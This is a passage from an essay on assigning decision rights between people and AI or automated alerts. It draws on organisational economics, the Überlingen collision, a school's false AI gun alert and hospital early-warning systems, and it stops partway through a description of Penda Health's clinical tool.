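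People are also needed when a decision depends on values. A model can estimate how likely a caller is to become violent, but someone has to decide how much risk to staff is acceptable to spare a sick man a visit from the police, and answer for that choice. That person need not be the call-taker. Managers, staff and patients could agree on a rule in advance, and the call-taker could then handle the cases it doesn't fit.

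The argument that a person might catch rare failures is harder to assess. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. His judgement drew on an understanding of war that the system did not have. But one success doesn't show how often people in his position would get it right, and nobody can run enough trials of a nuclear alarm to find out. When a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, even a small chance of catching it can justify a person's time, unless waiting for the person is just as dangerous.

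Most organisations make routine decisions and can test whether human approval improves them. For a few months, a company can record what the machine proposed and what the reviewers changed. Experts can then judge a sample of the cases where the two differ, without knowing which version was the reviewer's. If the reviewers' changes are no better than the original proposals, the company should first check whether the reviewers had enough time and any information the machine lacked. If they had both, it can stop asking them to approve that kind of action and instead give them the kinds of cases where their changes did help.

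## Assigning the right to act and settling conflicts between person and machine

An organisation that wants a person to approve an action, or to take it without asking, must choose that person. This takes more than naming a job title, because the person needs both the ability to judge advice and the right to act on it. A doctor with the final say adds little if they can't tell good advice from bad, and a nurse who can tell may have no right to act. Economists described both situations in ordinary companies long before modern AI, and their models help show what an organisation gains and loses when it assigns a decision.

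### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In a simplified version of their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some would be disastrous, and all the projects look alike until someone studies them, so nobody picks at random. With probability E the superior learns which project is best, and with probability e the subordinate does. The superior has formal authority throughout.

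| Who knows which project is best | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The superior | E | The superior chooses |
| Only the subordinate | (1 − E) × e | The subordinate proposes and the superior approves |
| Neither | (1 − E) × (1 − e) | Nothing |

An uninformed superior approves a subordinate's proposal because, on average, it is better than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior signs the approval.

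A machine can take the subordinate's place. Suppose a doctor who reviews an AI's proposals can form an independent view in 30% of cases, and the AI has a proposal in 90%. Out of 100 cases, the doctor decides 30, the AI in effect decides 63, and nothing happens in the other seven. The doctor's signature will be in the log for all 93 actions. To find out who is deciding, an auditor should therefore ask how often the reviewer could have reached a view without the machine.

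The doctor in this example need not be careless. If B is the value of the superior's best choice, and a is the share of that value which the subordinate's proposals deliver on average, then

value to the superior = B × [E + (1 − E) × e × a].

Each percentage point added to E is worth 1% of B × (1 − a × e). If a is 0.8, that is 0.6% of B when the machine has a proposal half the time, and 0.24% when it has one 95% of the time. The reward for independent knowledge is 60% lower with the better machine, so a busy reviewer has good reason to study the cases less.

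Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority. People who review AI output often face both. So real authority probably shifts to the machine fastest in the busiest units, where managers are least likely to have time to notice.

The model also covers the worker who knows that an alarm is right but has no authority to act on it. In theory this worker should do well if the superior is within reach and thinks such proposals are usually worthwhile, because an uninformed superior will then approve any sensible proposal. A nurse whose doctor is in the operating theatre has the information but no authority of either kind.

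The superior can hand over formal authority, which gives the subordinate more reason to find things out but costs the superior some control. Suppose doctors know the right response to 30% of alarms, nurses investigate and understand 50%, and a nurse's choice is worth 80% of the doctor's ideal:

- With doctors in charge, the ward gets 58% of the ideal result (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8).
- If nurses get the right to decide and nothing else changes, the ward gets 55% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3).
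- If having the right leads nurses to investigate and understand 90% of alarms, the ward gets 75% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3).

Delegation pays here only because nurses start to investigate more, so a hospital that gives them the right to act should also give them time to look into alarms. (The calculation leaves out delay. If alarms can't wait for a doctor, delegation is worth more.)

A superior can also take back the right to act. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and companies can delegate only informally. A standing authorisation therefore works only to the extent that staff believe managers will honour it. If the hospital reprimands the first nurse who uses one needlessly, the others will probably go back to phoning the doctor.

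Unlike usable authority, real authority does not require a person to hold any right. The analysts at Marshall had real authority because the operators relied on them to interpret the leak alarms.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), Jensen and Meckling distinguish knowledge that is easy to pass on from knowledge that is hard to pass on. A nurse can read out a blood pressure over the phone in five seconds, but will find it much harder to convey that a patient looks worse than yesterday in a way that is difficult to name. An organisation can either pass the knowledge to the person who has the right to decide or give that right to the person who has the knowledge.

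Moving the right closer to the work reduces losses from poor information. It increases losses from people who pursue their own aims instead of the organisation's. The best place for the right is where the two losses add up to least. A power company might estimate its yearly losses like this:

| Who decides | Loss from poor or late information | Loss from conflicting aims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
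| Regional manager | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Shift supervisor | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Operator | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The supervisor should decide. But if the company sets clear written limits on what an operator may do, and this cuts the operator's second figure from 45 to 20, the operator's total falls to 30 and the operator becomes the best choice. Written limits can therefore let an organisation delegate more.

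AI changes this trade-off because its output takes almost no effort to send. A head office can look at every alert from every site, and may want to make the decisions too. This works if the alert contains what the reviewer needs to know. But if the decision depends on local knowledge, such as whether a drama class is using a toy gun that afternoon, a central reviewer may have no more information than the machine.

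In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans model an employer who can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the employer's aims better, but a person without the right to decide has little reason to study the case. If the employer needs that effort, the person is more likely to be the better choice to hold authority, and the employer may even do better by investing less in the AI's reliability.

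This could happen in a hypothetical hospital where an AI settles 80% of cases correctly and an attentive doctor corrects 70% of its mistakes, so 94% of cases end well. A better AI settles 90% correctly, but the doctor now finds so few mistakes that attention slips and only 30% of them are corrected, which lowers the total to 93%. The drop is a good reason to measure the reviewers again after every upgrade. It does little to justify buying a worse AI, since one that settled 95% correctly would give 96.5% with the same inattentive doctor, and planting errors may be a better way to keep the doctor alert.

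### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Unclear rights are especially dangerous when two parties give orders about the same thing at once. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for the airspace, with one controller working while his colleague rested.

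| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly from 36,000 to 35,000 feet. |
| 38 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obey. The Tupolev's crew keep descending. |
| 29 | The controller has heard no reply and repeats his order. The Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. He then tells them that the traffic is to their right, but it is to their left. |
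| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller is busy with another aircraft and misses it. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed and understood the TCAS advisory. One of them pointed out that it was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both instructions were clear, but they conflicted, and the controller's had come seven seconds earlier.

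The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Either instruction could have kept them apart if both crews had acted on the same one. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. The controller acted too late to keep the required distance, but the Tupolev would still have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet.

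The rules did not make clear which instruction prevailed. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, quotes the German investigators' finding that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". ICAO's procedures at the time let the captain choose the best way to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew could find support in it for what they did.

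Russia objected to the emphasis on the Tupolev's crew. It argued that the crew could not follow TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller told them of traffic above. That may explain why they didn't start climbing late in the encounter, but they had been descending for only two seconds when the first TCAS instruction to climb came. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have prevented the collision because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev down. But they would have had to guess whether the Tupolev's crew would follow the controller or TCAS. If they had expected the Tupolev to descend and had climbed, and its crew had then followed TCAS and climbed too, the aircraft could still have collided.

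The accident also shows the need for adequate staffing. According to Johnson, the investigators found that managers had for years tolerated having one controller work alone at night, and that maintenance work that evening had deprived the controller of support he needed. A second controller might well have separated the aircraft before TCAS issued any alert. But an organisation can't rely on preventing every conflict, so it still needs a rule for the ones that occur.

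### Deciding in advance whose instruction prevails

Three months after the collision, the German investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees. ICAO did so in November 2003.

A rule on whether pilots follow TCAS or the controller has to bind both crews. If one airline tells its pilots to obey TCAS and another tells its pilots to obey the controller, their aircraft can collide as two did over Überlingen in 2002, even if every pilot follows the manual. Giving the captain final authority over the aircraft doesn't prevent this, because each aircraft has its own captain, and both captains had that authority at Überlingen.

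The rule also has to bind the controller, who could otherwise keep giving instructions that the pilot must ignore. But the controller's duty to stop begins only when the pilot reports the advisory. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after it was issued, and the controller repeated his order during that time. The investigators therefore also recommended sending advisories to the controller's screen automatically.

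TCAS's priority over the controller covers only one manoeuvre, usually lasts well under a minute, and applies when TCAS has fresher data than the controller and can coordinate both aircraft. The controller is in charge again once the conflict is over. An organisation that gives an AI system priority over staff should likewise specify what starts that priority, which actions it covers, what ends it, and what evidence a person needs to depart from it.

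When a person and a machine conflict in the air, a rule must settle which one prevails, because an aircraft can't stop and wait. Where stopping is safe, as it is for a fire truck beside a runway, a better rule is that either the person or the machine may stop the action, and it goes ahead only if both agree. The runway lights at LaGuardia follow this rule on paper, since a driver with a clearance must still wait at a red light.

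Suppose a controller wrongly clears a vehicle in one of every 10,000 crossings, and the lights fail to show red in one of every 100 such cases. If drivers cross only when both the controller and the lights allow it, and the two failures are independent, one crossing in a million goes ahead wrongly. If drivers treat the clearance as permission to ignore the lights, the rate is one in 10,000. Requiring both means that vehicles will sometimes wait for no reason, and if that happens often, drivers will start to discount the lights.

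A hospital can use the same test to settle disagreements between a doctor and an AI. If the AI flags a dose and the patient can safely wait ten minutes, the hospital can have the warning block the drug until a pharmacist has reviewed it. If the patient can't wait, the doctor should usually decide, because the doctor can see the patient and may know why the dose is unusual. The hospital should put this rule in writing before the first disagreement.

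### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

At Überlingen, two instructions arrived together. At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, the people with the right to decide had already settled the matter when someone else, unaware of their decision, reopened it.

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's staff review a possible gun before they forward an alert to the schools. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025), trained staff in its safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes".

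At 7:04 p.m. the system sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School. By 7:06 two safety officials and a police liaison had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

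The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos with three friends after football practice. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts what happened next, as the students describe it in a lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers, who had not seen the cancellation, made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

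The AI made a mistake, and human reviewers caught it in two minutes. An auditor who checked only the reviewers' decisions would record a correct override. The harm came from a second route to the police that bypassed the reviewers.

The principal was not authorized to validate an alert but had the image and a phone. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal told investigators for Maryland's Inspector General for Education about opening a link in a text message, watching the video and pausing it to enlarge the image. The principal also described trying to reach safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

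In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the school principal had real authority that evening. Officers at the precinct could not judge the alert themselves, and the principal was reporting a weapon, so they acted. The three people who were better informed had formal authority over the alert but took no part in the phone call.

WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. Matthews adds that investigators found weaknesses in school procedures that let staff pass cancelled alerts to the police as active threats. The reviewers' decision to cancel closed the alert inside the system but had no force outside it, even though a police liaison had taken part in the decision.

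According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), the students' lawsuit alleges that the schools had "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The district says that it had protocols and that staff needed to follow them. It did have a rule about who could cancel an alert, but such a rule is incomplete unless everyone who could revive the alert must check whether someone has cancelled it. Training is also in dispute. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person, but provided no attendance records.

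Since the incident, the district has told administrators with concerns to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools, so that the question goes to someone who knows the alert's status. But the principal had already tried to reach safety staff that evening, and the district's update has no instruction for a principal whose call goes unanswered.

Sending alerts to fewer people would also help. Fifteen people received this one, five from the school system and ten from the police department, and the inspector general recommended reviewing that number. If each recipient had a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling for a police response, fifteen recipients would produce about 15 needless responses per 1,000 cancelled alerts, and three would produce about three. But fewer people could then catch a real gun that the reviewers had dismissed.

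A district can keep most of that protection by letting anyone who sees or hears something dangerous call the police at once. But a person who has only the image that the reviewers have already judged should have to ask them to reopen the case. The police dispatcher can enforce this by asking whether the caller saw the weapon or a picture of it, and what the alert's current status is.

### Written rights in four industries

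Some industries have written rules on who may act in an emergency and who must comply. The rules below mostly concern conventional automation, but they would apply just as well to an operator who gets a warning from AI.

| Industry and rule | Who may act | Condition or limit | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: rules on resolution advisories | The pilot, without asking | TCAS issues an advisory, and following it would not endanger the aircraft | The controller must not alter the flight path once the pilot reports it |
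| Electricity: NERC standards TOP-001 and EOP-011 | The transmission operator, by its own actions or by instructing others | The action keeps its part of the grid reliable | Power plants and local utilities must comply unless they physically can't or it would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements |
| Nuclear power: 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The plant's staff, with a licensed senior operator's approval | The action departs from the licence, is "immediately needed" to protect the public, and no adequate permitted action is "immediately apparent" | The plant must notify the regulator within an hour |
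| Pipelines: 49 CFR 195.446 | The controller, as the company defines the role | The company must define it for normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | The company must also define the role of anyone who can "direct or supersede" the controller |

The nuclear rule requires a senior operator's consent in an emergency, and the regulations avoid most of the delay this could cause by requiring a senior operator to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. A hospital that wants a doctor's approval within five minutes would similarly need a doctor on the ward, or one on call with no duties that could keep them from answering.

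The rule also covers a situation that designers of AI systems often leave out, where the approved procedures are wrong for the case. It allows staff to break a licence condition, but only if no action within the rules would adequately protect the public. Few organisations have an equivalent rule for staff who can see that every option the software permits is bad.

On the electricity grid, the hardest decision is to shed load, which means cutting off some customers so that the whole network doesn't fail. NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, requires plans for operators to do this manually "in a timeframe adequate for mitigating the Emergency". An operator who had to get an executive's approval first might not meet that standard. If operators are too slow and the grid's frequency drops too far, relays shed load automatically, without anyone's consent.

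The blackout of 14 August 2003, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, showed the limits of such a right. The official investigators concluded that shedding enough load in northern Ohio would have stopped the blackout from spreading beyond that area. But the alarm software in the local utility's control room had failed without the operators realising it, so they didn't know they needed to use their authority. The investigators also recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. This is a practical answer to the problem that Baker and colleagues describe, because protection written into an outside rule is harder to withdraw than a manager's promise when a decision has cost the company money.

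The pipeline rule is the weakest of the four in one respect. It makes the company define the controller's authority but doesn't itself give the controller the right to shut down a line, so a company could comply by defining that authority narrowly. Its clause on people who can direct or supersede the controller is more useful, because an auditor can ask for a list of them. At Marshall, such a list would have shown either that the analyst had no authority to decide whether an alarm was false, or that the company had given that authority to someone unqualified.

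### A decision-rights table

An organisation can put its rules in a table with one row for each action. Each row should start with the action rather than a job title, because a rule such as "the ward doctor is responsible for deteriorating patients" doesn't specify what a nurse may do before the doctor arrives. The evidence required for the action should be specific enough that two people would interpret it the same way, such as "systolic pressure below 90 on two readings" rather than "signs of shock".

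Anyone with the right to cancel an action should have at least as much information as the person who took it. Otherwise, a doctor at home can rely on a two-minute phone call to cancel a decision that a nurse made at the bedside. The table should also show whether an action continues while people argue about it.

The last column needs the most care because staff often discover gaps in it only when someone can't be reached. Each entry should either allow the action to go ahead, if waiting would do more harm, or pass the decision to a named role after a fixed time.

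The table below is for the hypothetical ward. Its medical limits are illustrative, and clinicians at a real hospital would have to set their own.

| Action | Who may take it | On what evidence | Within what limits | Who may countermand it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the patient | The nurse for that bed | Any alert from the software | Within 15 minutes, with breathing rate and blood pressure measured by hand | Nobody | After 15 minutes the alert goes to the nurse in charge, who checks the patient |
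| Start oxygen | The nurse for that bed | Low oxygen reading, confirmed with a second sensor | Up to a set flow, and not for patients whose chart forbids it | A doctor who has seen the patient or the current readings | The nurse goes ahead and keeps calling the doctor |
| Give a first small dose of fluid | A nurse with the required training | Systolic pressure below 90 on two readings five minutes apart | One dose of 250 ml, and not for patients with heart or kidney failure | A doctor who has seen the patient or the current readings | The nurse gives the one dose and calls the emergency team |
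| Call the emergency team | Any member of staff | A failed check, or serious worry without any alert | None | Only the team's leader, at the bedside | The caller rings the hospital's emergency number again and the nurse in charge sends someone in person |
| Prescribe an antibiotic | The ward doctor | The nurse's check and the doctor's own assessment | The hospital's approved list | The senior doctor on call | After 10 minutes the request goes to the senior doctor on call, and after 10 more to the emergency team |
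| Cancel the alert | The nurse for that bed, after the check | Normal readings taken by hand | For one hour, after which the software may alert again | The nurse in charge or a doctor, on new evidence only | The alert stays open |
| Switch off the software's alerts | The nurse in charge | Repeated alerts that hand readings contradict, or a known fault | Until the end of the shift, with hourly checks by hand instead | The hospital's safety officer | The nurse in charge switches them off and reports it |

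The row on cancelling an alert applies the lesson from Kenwood. Once someone cancels an alert, anyone can reopen the case, but only with new evidence. The cancellation also expires after an hour, because a patient who was well may have deteriorated by then.

The oxygen and fluid rows are standing authorisations, but they give the nurse less freedom than they seem to. A nurse can start oxygen if a second sensor supports the software's alert, but not on the alert alone, so a wrong alert can't lead to treatment by itself. The extra reading delays treatment by perhaps a minute or two.

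Before adopting the table, the ward can try it on cases from its audit. For each case, two people working separately use the table to work out who could have acted, and when. If their answers differ, the row is ambiguous. If they agree that nobody could have acted in time, the ward has to change the right or put someone who holds it closer to the patient.

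## Getting a warning from the person who sees it to someone who may act

A decision-rights table specifies who may act, but a warning often reaches somebody else first. On the hypothetical ward, the nurse sees the alert, but only a doctor may prescribe the antibiotic. An organisation can close that gap in four ways, which it can combine.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation to a named person with a deadline | The nurse calls a particular doctor, and the call goes to a second doctor if the first doesn't answer in time | Each handover takes time, and the doctor may not believe the warning |
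| A dedicated team that screens alarms | Trained staff check every alert and pass on those that look real | The team costs money and will dismiss some true alarms |
| Standing authorisation for limited steps | The nurse may take certain steps without asking | It covers only the steps that somebody foresaw |
| A trigger agreed in advance | The action follows once a measurement or forecast passes an agreed level | It sometimes acts in vain, and nobody weighs what the measurement leaves out |

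Most of the evidence comes from hospitals that use statistical or machine-learning models to predict which patients will get worse, but the evidence from clinics in Kenya is about a modern language model.

### Persuading a doctor by telephone

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail. Duke University's hospital in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates emergency department patients' risk of sepsis. Nurses on the rapid response team watched these estimates and telephoned the department's doctors, who decided on treatment.

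*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how nurses passed an AI system's warnings to doctors, following what PS News (2023) calls a two-year study. An earlier paper on the same project (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. The nurses had the information but not the authority to decide what to do, and some doctors met their calls with indifference or suspicion, according to the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, one nurse had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

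The nurses found their own ways to get doctors to listen. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how they used their knowledge of the team's schedules, gauged doctors' moods by asking how they were, and drew on their clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and say organisations often overlook it.

The study was an ethnography with no comparison group, so it can't show whether Sepsis Watch saved lives. An auditor looking at a flowchart would see a warning passed on by one phone call, but the study shows that this route depended on nurses who knew when to call and what to say. If those nurses left, the route could fail even if the software and rules stayed the same.

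A hospital can write some of this skill into the procedure. The nurse should have a finding to report, such as a breathing rate counted by hand, as well as a score. The doctor should have to give an answer the nurse can act on: "I'm coming", "do this meanwhile", or "no, because". A doctor who says only "thanks for letting me know" has not decided anything, so the nurse should treat that as no reply.

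A deadline also needs a second person to take the request if the first doesn't answer in time. The ward's table gives the ward doctor ten minutes to answer about an antibiotic and then passes the request to the senior doctor on call. Suppose each answers within ten minutes 70% of the time. The nurse then has an answer within 20 minutes in 91% of cases (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If waiting 20 minutes for the ward doctor alone works 80% of the time, passing the request on cuts the failure rate from 20% to 9%. But the 91% assumes that the senior doctor is just as likely to answer when the ward doctor hasn't. If a cardiac arrest usually occupies both, adding the senior doctor helps little, and the hospital should choose a backup who doesn't attend arrests.

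### A team between the alarm and the doctor

Many hospitals have rapid response teams, which bring intensive care skills to patients on ordinary wards. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures of this system to problems with monitoring patients and calling the team, both of which depend on individual bedside staff.

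One British hospital used conventional automation to send abnormal vital signs directly to the team, so nobody had to pass the warning on. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared patients before and after the change. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else improved in the meantime.

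Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, put a person between the software and the team. Its Advance Alert Monitor, a statistical model, scores ward patients every hour and raises an alert when the risk of death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours reaches 8%. The alert then travels as follows:

1. A specially trained nurse working remotely sees the alert and reviews the patient's record. Ward staff don't see it.
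2. The remote nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients and is on duty at all hours.
3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor decides whether to start a rescue plan, call in palliative care specialists, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that staff complete the agreed steps.

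The doctor keeps the authority to decide but hears from a colleague who has just assessed the patient. This route involves several handovers, and there is time for them because the model gives about 12 hours' warning. The same route would be too slow in an emergency that left only minutes to act.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals, one after another, between 2016 and 2019. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) used the same model to find patients who reached the threshold at hospitals that did not yet have the system. In the 30 days after reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died where the system was running and 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment for differences between the patients and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).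 Deaths did not rise among patients who never triggered an alert, so the extra attention to other patients doesn't seem to have harmed them.

This was not a randomised trial. For practical reasons, Kaiser chose the order in which most of the hospitals started using the alerts, and Escobar and colleagues can't rule out the effect of a wider change in the hospitals' culture. They also found no clinically significant difference in the treatments patients received or how often staff measured vital signs. Staff may have given the same treatments sooner, but the researchers couldn't tell this from the records. Without a visible change in care, it is harder to be sure that the alerts caused the fall in deaths.

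Screening alerts can be worthwhile even when the software is good. The hypothetical ward's software raises 130 alerts, of which 32 are true. If a screening nurse dismisses 80% of the false alerts and passes on 95% of the true ones, the doctors get about 50 calls, and the share that concern a deteriorating patient rises from 25% to 61%. However, the nurse would wrongly dismiss the alerts for one or two deteriorating patients, and the hospital would have to pay the nurse's salary. At Kaiser's rate of one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a remote nurse covering 700 patients would review 20 alerts a day. A hospital with 100 patients would have only three a day, too few to justify a separate post, so it might share a screener with other hospitals.

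### Alerting the ward directly

At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a machine-learning system called CHARTWatch alerted doctors and nurses on the general medicine wards directly, and the hospital set out a care pathway for high-risk patients. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a 26% reduction in that risk.

That figure compares general medicine patients before and after the system arrived. Verma and colleagues (2024), who evaluated the system, also followed patients on specialist wards without the alerts. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, a review, the study covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 specialist ward admissions. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% on the general medicine wards and from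 2.1% to 1.9% on the specialist wards. After adjustment, the relative reductions were 26% and 11%.

The difference between those two falls is a better measure of the system's effect, because both groups of wards went through the same years, including the start of the pandemic. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the risk of death was 17% lower than the specialist wards' trend would predict, with a range from about 48% lower to 32% higher. CHARTWatch may well have saved lives, but the study is too small to show it.

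### Trials since 2025

A larger and better-designed trial tested CONCERN, a machine-learning system that analyzes nurses' documentation. Nurses who are worried about a patient often check on them more frequently, or write more, before the vital signs change. According to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, nurses can find it hard to put this worry into words or justify it to others. CONCERN turns the pattern into a risk score that the whole care team can see, so the doctor learns some of what the nurse knows without a difficult phone call.

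Researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death and a 24.9% higher risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. More transfers could mean that staff acted on worries they would previously have kept to themselves. A hospital that adopts the system should still make sure it has enough intensive care beds.

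Two other recent studies are harder to interpret. *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation*, a before-and-after study, reported that the death rate fell from 11.48% to 7.75% after a hospital linked wearable monitors to its emergency team, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The study included only patients the team had sent to intensive care. If monitoring led the team to send patients who were less ill, the death rate in that group would fall even if monitoring saved no lives.

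In the other, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), an AI system raised alerts for 2,906 ward admissions. Staff could ignore the alerts, and they reassessed or treated only 48.4% of the patients within 24 hours. Of those patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest.

But the staff's response decided which group a patient was in, so a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, counted as "usual care". The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the other. If eight of the 31 happened too soon for anyone to respond, and those patients would otherwise have been reassessed, moving them to the other group would erase the difference. The 48.4% is more useful to an auditor, because it means that more than half of the alerts led to no recorded response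 within a day.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the protocol for a planned randomised trial of AI prediction of cardiac arrest. Groups of patients will move from usual care to the AI system in steps, so every site will eventually use it.

### Was it the model or the route?

Even a perfect randomised trial of this kind would not show a buyer how much of the effect came from the model and how much from the response route, because the two are tested together. Kaiser's comparison hospitals had neither the alerts nor the remote nurses, and CONCERN's comparison units had neither the score nor the shared display.

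To separate them, a health system would need four groups of hospitals. The numbers below are invented.

| Deaths per 10,000 admissions | Usual route | Dedicated team |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score based on vital signs | 200 | 180 |
| New AI model | 196 | 170 |

The team prevents 20 deaths without the new model, and introducing the model without the team prevents only four. A study that compared only the first and last groups would find 30 fewer deaths and might wrongly credit the AI. The researchers would have to count deaths among all admissions, because the two scores flag different patients.

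Such trials are rare because they need many more hospitals, and because few managers want to pay for a response team without the new software. Escobar and colleagues say future research should separate the two contributions. They also cite studies in which hospitals showed automated alerts to staff and deaths did not fall. In one, the ward nurses largely ignored the score. Those studies used different models in different hospitals, so they are only weak evidence that the route a warning takes matters.

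An older American trial did hold detection constant. Dexter and colleagues (2004) used a hospital computer to find patients who were due a vaccine. The computer either reminded the doctor to order the vaccine or sent nurses an order they could carry out under a standing authorisation. Influenza vaccination rates were 30% with reminders and 42% with standing orders, and pneumococcal rates were 31% and 51%. The computer's advice was the same, so the gain came from removing the need for a doctor to order each vaccine. Vaccination is simple and low-risk, but a nurse who starts a drug for a patient in shock needs tighter limits.

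A hospital can also shorten a warning's route by alerting the next person in the chain at the same time as the first. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert in the patient's record came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The trial tested the alert and the message together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from involving the pharmacist.

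### When the person who sees the warning may act

People who have the authority to act on a warning may still not act. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year in practice. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe, so they have the authority to decide. Penda's AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check their notes as they type, and returns green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. A red warning opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the plan unchanged.

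*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. For the second group, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the software's last check in at least one category still found a serious problem.

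At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda then changed several things:

- Engineers cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds.
- Managers coached clinicians to write their notes before sending the patient to the pharmacy, because a warning that came later was awkward to act on.
- A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and discussed cases in which it had helped.
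- Each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers.

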